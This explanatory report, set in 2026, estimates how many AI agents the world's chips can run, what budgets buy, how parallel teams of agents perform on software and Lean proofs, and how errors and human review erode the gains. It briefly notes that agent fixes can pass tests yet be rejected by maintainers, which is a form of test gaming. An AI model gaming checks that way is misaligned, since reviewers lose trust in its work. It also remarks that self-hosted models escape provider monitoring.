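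The number of chips has changed more than any other input to the 2025 sum. A single American site held 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, as many as Epoch AI had attributed to all of OpenAI ten months earlier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Google's traffic roughly tripled, from about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025 to 104 trillion by May 2026. These changes raise the count, while longer records lower it. Tokens per task have moved in both directions, since GPT-6 Astra writes about a third as much as Claude Fable 5.1 on the same tests. The biggest change is in task length, which is hard to include in the sum. The tasks in question took a person a couple of hours in 2025 and could take a week by November 2026.

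### Counting the chips still to come

Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that AI hardware at the end of 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model. Chip production depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor, so they use projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 to estimate the number of chips, and from that the number of agents. Running nonstop, the agents on the most capable models would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

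The estimate counts hours rather than finished work, so it doesn't adjust for an agent's speed or mistakes. It assumes that every chip runs agents, when many will train models or answer search queries. Construction delays could also keep some chips out of use.

Li and Bye doubt that there will be customers for all this computing. If just 20% of it earned money at current prices, providers would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Falling prices could narrow that gap by making more uses worthwhile, but they would also cut the revenue from each agent.

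AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 as part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, has a leading company in the same period using 6% of its computing to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. That speed is 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode already exceeds it at its fastest, though with a model far short of superintelligence. The forecast has fewer copies than Li and Bye's because each copy is so fast. For a research project whose steps have to follow one another, a million workers at that speed are more useful than 50 million at human speed.

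### What limits a single user

No single customer can reach any of these totals. Providers cap the requests and tokens an account can use each minute, and generally raise the caps as the customer spends more. A new account therefore can't start a million instances, even if its owner could pay for them.

Other customers also use the chips. Epoch AI estimated demand in May 2026 by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out at around 1 million written tokens per person per day. At Claude Opus 4.8's rate, that is nearly one human-equivalent worker per employee. Some of Apple's engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million written tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million with Kimi K2.6. At these rates, the 14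 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, a range that includes the 500 million the chips could write with long records. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, and expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models. In November, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

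Memory limits how many jobs a machine can run at once, because its chips' fast memory has to hold both the model's weights and the processed record of every job in progress. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) reports tests by the research centre imec on Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, which leaves almost no room for the records. With eight B300 chips, which have 2.3 terabytes between them, the machine could serve 16 coding sessions at once.

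Where electricity is scarce, the number of agents depends on how many each megawatt can support. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test measures this by replaying the work of real coding agents and counting how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks ran 61,400 agents per megawatt and 57.5 per chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 2,600 and 1.4 for its older H200 chips. Replacing old chips can therefore multiply the number of agents at a site without more power.

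The rate of 57.5 agents per chip is too high for the largest models. If Li and Bye used the same rate to reach 1.9 billion agents, they assumed about 33 million chips, and their range for frontier models works out to only one to five agents per chip. The 16 sessions of Kimi K3 on eight chips come to two per chip, although a single machine serves users less efficiently than a full rack.

### What $1 million a month buys

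For most buyers, money runs out long before chips do. Take an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra with a record of 128,000 tokens. At each step it rereads 127,000 tokens from the cache, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 1,000. At November 2026 prices the step costs

127,000 × $0.40/million + 1,000 × $8/million + 1,000 × $40/million ≈ $0.099

A budget of $1 million buys about 10 million of these steps, or about 10 billion written tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 uses 1.12 million tokens to do a person's day of work, so the budget covers 9,000 days, or a month's work from about 420 people. GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens, so the same budget covers a month's work from about 2,500 people.

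The same money pays for 74 professionals at the loaded cost of $78 an hour, or $13,520 a month each. The agents would therefore provide 6 to 34 times as much labour if they completed every task. At the two models' actual completion rates, the 420 falls to 86 and the 2,500 to 330. These figures combine older models' token counts with November prices, and a newer model should complete more tasks.

They also leave out human review of the work. At $7.09 per coding task, GPT-6 Astra's September average, the $1 million would pay for 141,000 attempts. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would occupy 136 people for the month and cost $1.8 million, nearly twice the AI bill.

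The instances are fewer than the workers they stand in for. Ten billion tokens a month is about 3,900 a second, enough for only 64 agents writing continuously at 60 tokens a second. Working agents pause for tools and often have shorter records, so the same budget usually runs more of them. At the "under $6 an hour" that Latent.Space reported for GPT-6 Astra, it would run around 230 agents day and night.

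This buyer uses less than two millionths of the 2.3 billion tokens a second that the world's chips could generate. Renting 7 million workers at the same rates would cost nearly $17 billion a month. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on computing in the whole third quarter of 2026. Only a very large company or a state could buy a labour force of that size, and the provider would notice. A company that owns its chips would have a cheaper labour force because it doesn't pay the provider's list price.

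### Who holds the capacity

Very few organisations control the supply of AI computing. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that in August 2026 the site had the computing power of 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips, its computers drew 946 megawatts and it had cost $35.8 billion. An Nvidia B200 or B300 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site has about 445,000 chips. At one to five agents per chip, it could run between 450,000 and 2.3 million frontier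 agents if it did nothing else.

China's largest sites are much smaller than Colossus 2. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power, and from that the number of chips inside. It estimates about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while Colossus 2 should pass 1.8 million in early 2027.

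| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, operating | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for computers | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 0.85 kW | 2.1 kW |

Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing. Converting its chips at the same rate as Colossus 2's gives 32,000 to 170,000 frontier agents. Even this is probably too high, because H100-equivalents don't account for memory, where Huawei is weakest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a gap that should shrink to 11 times by 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Still, 170,000 agents running around the clock would work as many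 hours as about 700,000 full-time staff, a large workforce for any one government project.

Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it on rented hardware, without an account with its developer. In aistack's tests, Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of a set of coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%, although the tasks may have been in Kimi K3's training data. Kimi K3 took a median of 38 minutes a task, about eight times as long as Anthropic's Claude Code. At 16 sessions per machine, running 1,000 instances takes 63 machines with about 500 chips in total. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford to rent these. aistack found that self-hosting probably doesn't save money but does free the user from a provider's rate limits. The company renting out the machines, rather than the model's developer, is then the only one that can monitor the work or cut off the user.

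## What do many instances achieve on a single problem?

A firm with 400 tax returns can give one to each of 400 instances because no return depends on another. When the instances all work on the same problem, they can either each attempt all of it, in which case one success is enough, or divide it into parts.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

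1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is only 0.95^100 = 0.6%. At $10 an attempt, 100 attempts cost $1,000, which is very little compared with a month of an expert's pay for solving the same problem.

The buyer still has to find the five or so good attempts among the 100. This costs almost nothing if a program can test them. If a person needs half an hour to review each one, reviewing all 100 takes 50 hours.

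An imperfect checker does more harm as the number of attempts grows. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, 100 attempts at a problem the agent can't solve have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer past it. Software tests can be much less reliable. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

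The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, so a benchmark must allow repeated attempts at each problem to distinguish it from an agent with a 5% chance on every problem.

| Attempts per problem | Solved if p is 5% on all | Solved if p is 10% on half, 0 on half |
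|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

METR's task data look more like the right-hand column, since a model's runs on the same task usually all pass or all fail. Real problems probably also vary more smoothly in difficulty than in this example. In a set with equal numbers of problems at success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt, ten attempts at each problem would solve 19% of the set, 100 would solve 43%, 1,000 would solve 68% and 10,000 would solve 91%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about a quarter of the problems, so very many instances help, but far less than the simple formula predicts. Giving the instances different methods or starting points makes their failures less alike.

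### Dividing the work

When instances share out a problem, the part that nobody can split limits the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Coordination can be worse, because it grows with the team. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours and splits evenly, but each worker has to spend an hour keeping in step with each of the others. A team of n then finishes in

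1,000/n + (n − 1) hours

Ten workers take 109 hours and 32 workers take 62. A hundred workers take 109 hours again, so they use ten times as much labour as the team of ten.

Agents also pass errors to one another. If ten agents work in sequence, each relying on the one before and right 95% of the time, the final result is right only 60% of the time. If a check after every stage corrects four-fifths of the errors, the figure rises to 90%.

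*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these problems matter by comparing single agents with teams on six benchmarks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every set-up had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each agent in a team could use less computing than an agent working alone. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. Centralised teams had a lead agent that handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, all the agents exchanged messages. Hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct messages between the others.

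The table shows how the success rates of the best and worst kinds of team differ from a single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

| Type of task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could look into different sources at once while a single agent worked through them one by one. In the block-building game Minecraft, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to separate agents, though the task needed only the crafting agent, and used much of its budget on messages. Coordination overhead was 58% in independent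 teams, 285% in centralised teams and 515% in hybrid teams.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing caused by failures between agents, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that stronger models need teams less, but the statistical model behind the finding explains only 37% of the variation in results.

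The study gave teams and single agents equal budgets, so it shows only whether a team uses a fixed amount of computing better than one agent does. Someone with a thousand idle instances needs to know whether a thousand times as much computing would solve the problem at all, or solve it sooner. A team might do both while wasting most of its tokens.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of increasing size on building applications. Tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight agents and then rose, while the team's total rose throughout. This too measures cost, not speed, so a larger team may still finish sooner.

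### Teams of dozens, and of thousands

Several projects in 2026 put far more than eight agents on one job. Three of them used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Costs in the table are at public prices, and the cost for Fermat's Last Theorem is a rough estimate.

| Project | Agents at once | Time | Cost of AI | Checker | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
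| Rewriting Bun | about 64 at peak | 11 days | $165,000 | test suite | 3 engineers for a year |
| Rewriting GitHub's Copilot runtime | – | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | tests and human review | a team for a year or two |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | dozens | 11 days | about $1 million | Lean | several years |
| Classification of finite simple groups in Lean | dozens | 24 days | – | Lean | 15 people for six years on one part |
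| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 in Lean | $6.5 million for output | Lean | open for about 90 years |

#### Software

An earlier, smaller project shows how a checker lets agents work with little supervision. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. One test was whether the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

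*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The project began with about three hours of discussion with Claude about how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and a trial on three files.

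The full run covered 1,448 files and went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded changes other agents hadn't saved. Sumner banned those commands and later split the agents into four groups of 16 and gave each group its own copy. For each file, one agent translated the code, two reviewed it for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning.

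Bun's developers had written their test suite in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version unchanged. The suite makes more than a million checks. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The finished version passed every test, but users and developers later found 19 faults that the old Zig version didn't have. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

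Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At $300,000 a year each, they would have cost $900,000, more than five times the AI bill, and taken 33 times as long. The AI was faster because many agents worked at once. If 64 agents worked around the clock for 11 days, they put in 16,900 hours, against about 6,200 for the three engineers. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, an average of 11 a second each. Claude models of this size write several times faster than that, so the agents must have spent most of their time reading, running tests or waiting. Rereading cached text was the largest part of the bill, at about $72,000 of the $165,000. At the lower price for cached text that Anthropic introduced in September, the same job would cost around $112,000.

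GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust more slowly. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the new code is 800,000 lines long. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old code piece by piece, in 128 changes, and kept releasing new versions meanwhile. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have taken a year or two. By that estimate, the project was four to seven times faster than people alone, compared with 33 times for Bun.

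Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. Those headlines left out the other people who reviewed the code. The average change had over 6,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a common guideline for careful review, reading all 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on the automated tests.

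#### Translating known proofs

In August 2026 Claude agents rewrote the 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which requires spelling out every step that a human reader would take for granted. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

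The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can prove a statement by assuming that those below it are true, while other agents prove those. The tree records what is finished and what is missing, so agents need few messages to coordinate. A false statement near the bottom would waste all the work that depends on it, so other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

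People wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. The agents' forecasts were poor. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens with a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which would cost $300,000 at that model's public price. If they read as much for each token written as the Bun agents did, the total cost would be about $1 million. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard called the result extraordinary as formalisation, but thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Smaller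 teams can also do useful work of this kind. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to have agents formalise another well-known theorem, about writing numbers as sums of three primes, in three days.

A long chain of dependent steps can limit the gain from extra agents. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how a Tsinghua University team formalised part of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The team's proof had 30,298 statements, and its longest chain had 458, each depending on the one before. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, no number of agents could make the work more than 66 times faster (30,298 divided by 458). Running tasks in parallel made it only 4.2 times faster, partly because the system made any change that might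 affect the whole project one at a time.

Axiom Math, a start-up, finished formalising the whole classification of finite simple groups in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing the agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The staff also gave the agents a blueprint to start from, and the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), names 31 contributors. The 24 days therefore understate the human effort. No source estimates how long people would have needed for the whole classification, but 15 people once spent six years formalising a single theorem in it.

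Lean also exposed mistakes in the human proof. Axiom's team had to resolve 34 significant departures from the published arguments. But Lean only guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, whereas the classification needs definitions of sixteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, among others, so people have much more to check to be sure that Lean has verified the right theorem.

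#### A new proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, starting from smooth motion, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents had no finished proof to translate.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff steered the work. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, some looking for a proof that the motion stays smooth and some for a proof that it breaks down. This made it less likely that all the groups would fail for the same reason. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the simpler Euler equations in around 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the open problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They also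 used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about 270 each, or three an hour. Since 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, most pairs never exchanged a message directly unless agents broadcast to large groups. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens, around 13 million each. At the human thinking speed of about 30,000 tokens an hour, one person would need over 2,000 years of full-time thought to produce that many.

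OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The internal model has no public price, but at GPT-6 Astra's rate the output would cost $6.5 million. Willison calculates $15 million for the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried. More than half of those tokens therefore went to the Euler question and to problems for which OpenAI announced no solution at the time.

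It is unclear how much the size of the team mattered, because OpenAI didn't report a run with 100 or 1,000 agents. The agents also benefited from human work. Scientific American traces the idea of using the outside force to break the equations to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used this approach, with help from AI, to settle a version of the Euler question in August. OpenAI denies that its agents or researchers saw their unpublished work. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the 88 hours don't include the years mathematicians spent on the published work available to them.

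### Parallel labour in AI research

Checking a proof takes little work compared with finding it, but the usual check in AI research is an experiment, which needs chips. Experiments made up most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 20 experiments a day and its researchers propose 20. Twice as many researchers might propose 40, but the chips would still run 20. The laboratory would gain from choosing the best 20 and interpreting the results more carefully, but progress wouldn't double. Researchers also duplicate one another's ideas, and copies of the same model probably do so more than people do.

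Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of AI progress:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55 = 1.46. Doubling the chips as well multiplies it by 2.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can partly replace chips, always at the same rate in percentage terms, which means the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. When σ is below 1, labour and chips are complements and extra labour soon stops helping, while above 1 they are substitutes. The table shows how much progress speeds up when labour grows and computing stays fixed, with the same starting weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

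| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 45 | 318 |

The three assumptions give nearly the same answer when staff numbers double, so data on ordinary staff growth are little help in distinguishing them. But their answers differ by a factor of more than 100 for a thousandfold increase, which AI agents might one day provide.

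Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured total research computing, the estimate implied that labour and chips are substitutes. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments might have to grow with the largest models, it implied that labour and chips are complements. Both estimates are weak because the data cover few companies and years.

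#### How much more work AI researchers do

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software as in 2021–2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that it still implies agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagree.

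If researchers used to spend half their time coding and agents speed up nothing else, the same kind of formula gives an output of

8^0.5 = 2.83 times the old level

This result hardly depends on whether more code can make up for less of the other work. Total output rises by a factor of 2.75 if it mostly can't and 2.91 if it can. In the first case, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so agents would need to have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. In the second, researchers would have moved towards coding, and agents would need to have made it only about five times faster.

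The quality of the code matters more. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the true increase is about 4.4 times. The gain in output falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times after also adjusting for agents speeding up low-stakes code more than important code. Researchers may also produce code that they wouldn't have written by hand and that adds little to the research. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times.

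Other measurements also show large gains on some work. METR (2026) examined records of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January and estimated that it sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. METR treats the estimates as an upper limit on the gain in value, because people don't create ten times as much value when such tasks get ten times faster. In OpenAI's public Codex repository, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's accepted changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours unaided, as estimated by AI models.

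These gains in labour produce smaller gains in the speed of AI progress. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83-fold increase in labour makes progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would take a 3.5-fold increase. This could explain why Anthropic wrote in April that AI was well short of doubling the speed of its overall progress. Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies progress by about 1.6.

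Agents could also make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments. If they reached the same results with half the computing, progress under Greenblatt's formula would be 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast, the same as if the number of chips had doubled and slightly less than if the number of researchers had doubled.

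## When does unreliability cancel the gain in speed?

The teams that rewrote Bun and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could leave agents running for days because a test suite or Lean rejected bad work at almost no cost. Most professional work has no such checker. A contract clause or a floor plan can look finished and still be wrong, so a person has to check it. Redoing failed work is only part of the problem. Reviewers miss some errors, one person can check the work of only a few agents, and in a long job an early mistake spoils the work that depends on it.

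### Errors nobody notices

Suppose a professional does a task for $100 and a model does it for $5, so a firm saves $95 each time it uses the model. The model also makes five more errors per hundred tasks than the professional, and nobody catches them. Over a hundred tasks, the firm saves $9,500 and pays for five extra errors. It breaks even when each error costs

$95 / 0.05 = $1,900

The model loses money if each extra error costs more than $1,900. A clumsy caption on a slide costs much less than that, but a missed filing deadline can cost much more. Making the model free would raise the break-even point only to $2,000, whereas halving the number of extra errors would double it to $3,800.

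A firm may not discover until late whether using AI saves it money, because a few errors can cost far more than the rest. If one error in 400 costs $1 million and the others cost $50 each, the average error costs about $2,550, and the firm loses money in the long run. But the first $1 million error comes, on average, only after 8,000 tasks, and until then the firm appears to save more than $92 a task.

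Reviewing the model's work raises the break-even point. If a $25 check catches four of the five extra errors per hundred tasks, the firm saves $70 a task and lets through one extra error per hundred, so it breaks even when an error costs $7,000. The check prevents an error on 4% of tasks, so it is worth buying only if an error costs more than $625 ($25 divided by 4%). The firm should therefore use the model unchecked when an error costs less than $625, check its work between $625 and $7,000, and give the task to the professional above that.

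In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) conclude that supervision matters much more than the cost of errors when AI is used in security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible break-ins. In their model, most set-ups lost money once they counted the time analysts spend checking the AI's output and redoing what it gets wrong. Letting the most accurate models work without supervision raised the investment a centre could justify from about 10% of its operating costs to 80–90%. Removing the cost of redoing mistakes raised it only to 20%.

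Casoria and colleagues assume that the final work is always as good as an analyst's. They count only the cost of fixing errors that somebody found, but a security centre's worst error is a break-in that it never finds. Their result is good evidence that checking takes up more of the gain than redoing work does, but weak evidence that a centre could safely stop checking.

### How many agents one person can check

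Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and a person needs ten minutes to check the result. Five agents keep the person fully occupied, checking six results an hour. If the agents become ten times faster, two are enough to occupy the person, who still checks six results an hour. The extra speed doesn't increase output unless checking also gets faster.

On GDPval, reviewing a task took a little over a quarter as long as doing it, so someone who only reviews can deliver at most 3.7 times as much as someone who does the work, however many agents are running.

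The reviewer can get past this limit by reading less carefully. Suppose one result in ten is bad, a ten-minute check catches 80% of the bad ones and a five-minute check catches 50%. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer doing ten-minute checks gets through 48 results and misses about one bad one. With five-minute checks, the reviewer gets through 96 and misses about five. The doubled output shows up in the statistics at once, but the extra errors don't.

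Something like this may be happening in software. Faros AI, a company that measures the work of engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that by May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. The data come from ordinary work with no control group, so the same pattern could appear if teams had taken on riskier projects at the same time.

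People working with AI models can limit the quality of the work as well as the amount. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned them one of 13 AI models or none. The quality of the models' output when they worked alone rose steadily with the computing used to train them, but the quality of the work people did with the models hardly improved when the models were stronger. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough.

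The same trial is good evidence that AI can help despite its errors. People with AI earned 146% more per minute than those without it, counting bonuses for work that expert graders rated highly, and their average grade was 3.91 out of 7, compared with 3.32. These figures already account for the time they spent checking the model's output. The gain in earnings was $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but 34 cents on tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot, so Merali warns that the 34-cent figure may understate what agents can do.

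### Mistakes that build on one another

Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per desktop task in *OSWorld 2.0*. If every action had to be right, an agent that was right 99% of the time would finish 4% of such tasks, and one that was right 99.9% of the time would finish 73%. Real agents do better because they notice and undo some of their mistakes. But the calculation shows why a small difference in reliability that goes unnoticed in a short demonstration can determine whether a long job succeeds. The half-life model describes the same decline in success rate as tasks get longer.

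The amount of extra work also depends on when somebody finds the mistake. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each stage right completes a 20-stage job without an error 12% of the time. If the only check comes at the end, it needs on average about eight runs, or 164 stages of work, for one good result. If a check follows every stage and the agent repeats only the stages that fail, it needs about 22 stages of work.

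Those numbers are based on every retry having the same chance of success as the first attempt, and they exclude the cost of checking. The second method, checking every stage, needs 22 checks, while the first needs about eight. If each check takes a person ten minutes, the second method saves the agent's time but uses more of the person's. Since the person's time usually costs much more, checking every stage is worthwhile mainly when a program can do the checks or when the final check would take far longer than the others.

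### AI alone, AI with a person, or a person alone

In *UpBench*, a study from the freelance marketplace Upwork, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 322 simple fixed-price jobs from the site and had experienced freelancers write 5 to 20 requirements for each. A job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong and the agent tried again.

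| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

When the agents retried failed jobs after receiving feedback, they succeeded on 18% to 23% of them. Some of those retries might have succeeded without feedback, but Yi and colleagues didn't test this. The agents were also basic, with no web access, and all three models are now old.

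The researchers then asked which method a buyer should choose. If a finished job is worth V, and a method succeeds with probability s and costs c, its expected value is sV − c. A dearer and more reliable method overtakes a cheaper one when V exceeds

difference in cost / difference in success rate

This gives two thresholds. The buyer does best with AI alone below the first, with AI and human feedback between the two, and with a person above the second. Yi and colleagues plot the thresholds from simulated costs and expect them to vary with the model, the type of job and the price of labour.

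Suppose, with invented costs, that an AI attempt costs $1, a round of feedback $10, and a freelancer who succeeds 95% of the time $60. At Claude Sonnet 4's success rates, feedback becomes worthwhile when the job is worth $10/0.114 = $88, and the freelancer becomes the better choice at $49/0.438 = $112. AI with feedback is therefore best only for jobs worth between $88 and $112. If feedback costs $20, it is never the best choice, and the buyer should switch from AI alone to the freelancer at $107. One round of feedback closes only about a fifth of the gap between the AI's success rate and the freelancer's, so it has to cost less than about a fifth of what the freelancer costs.

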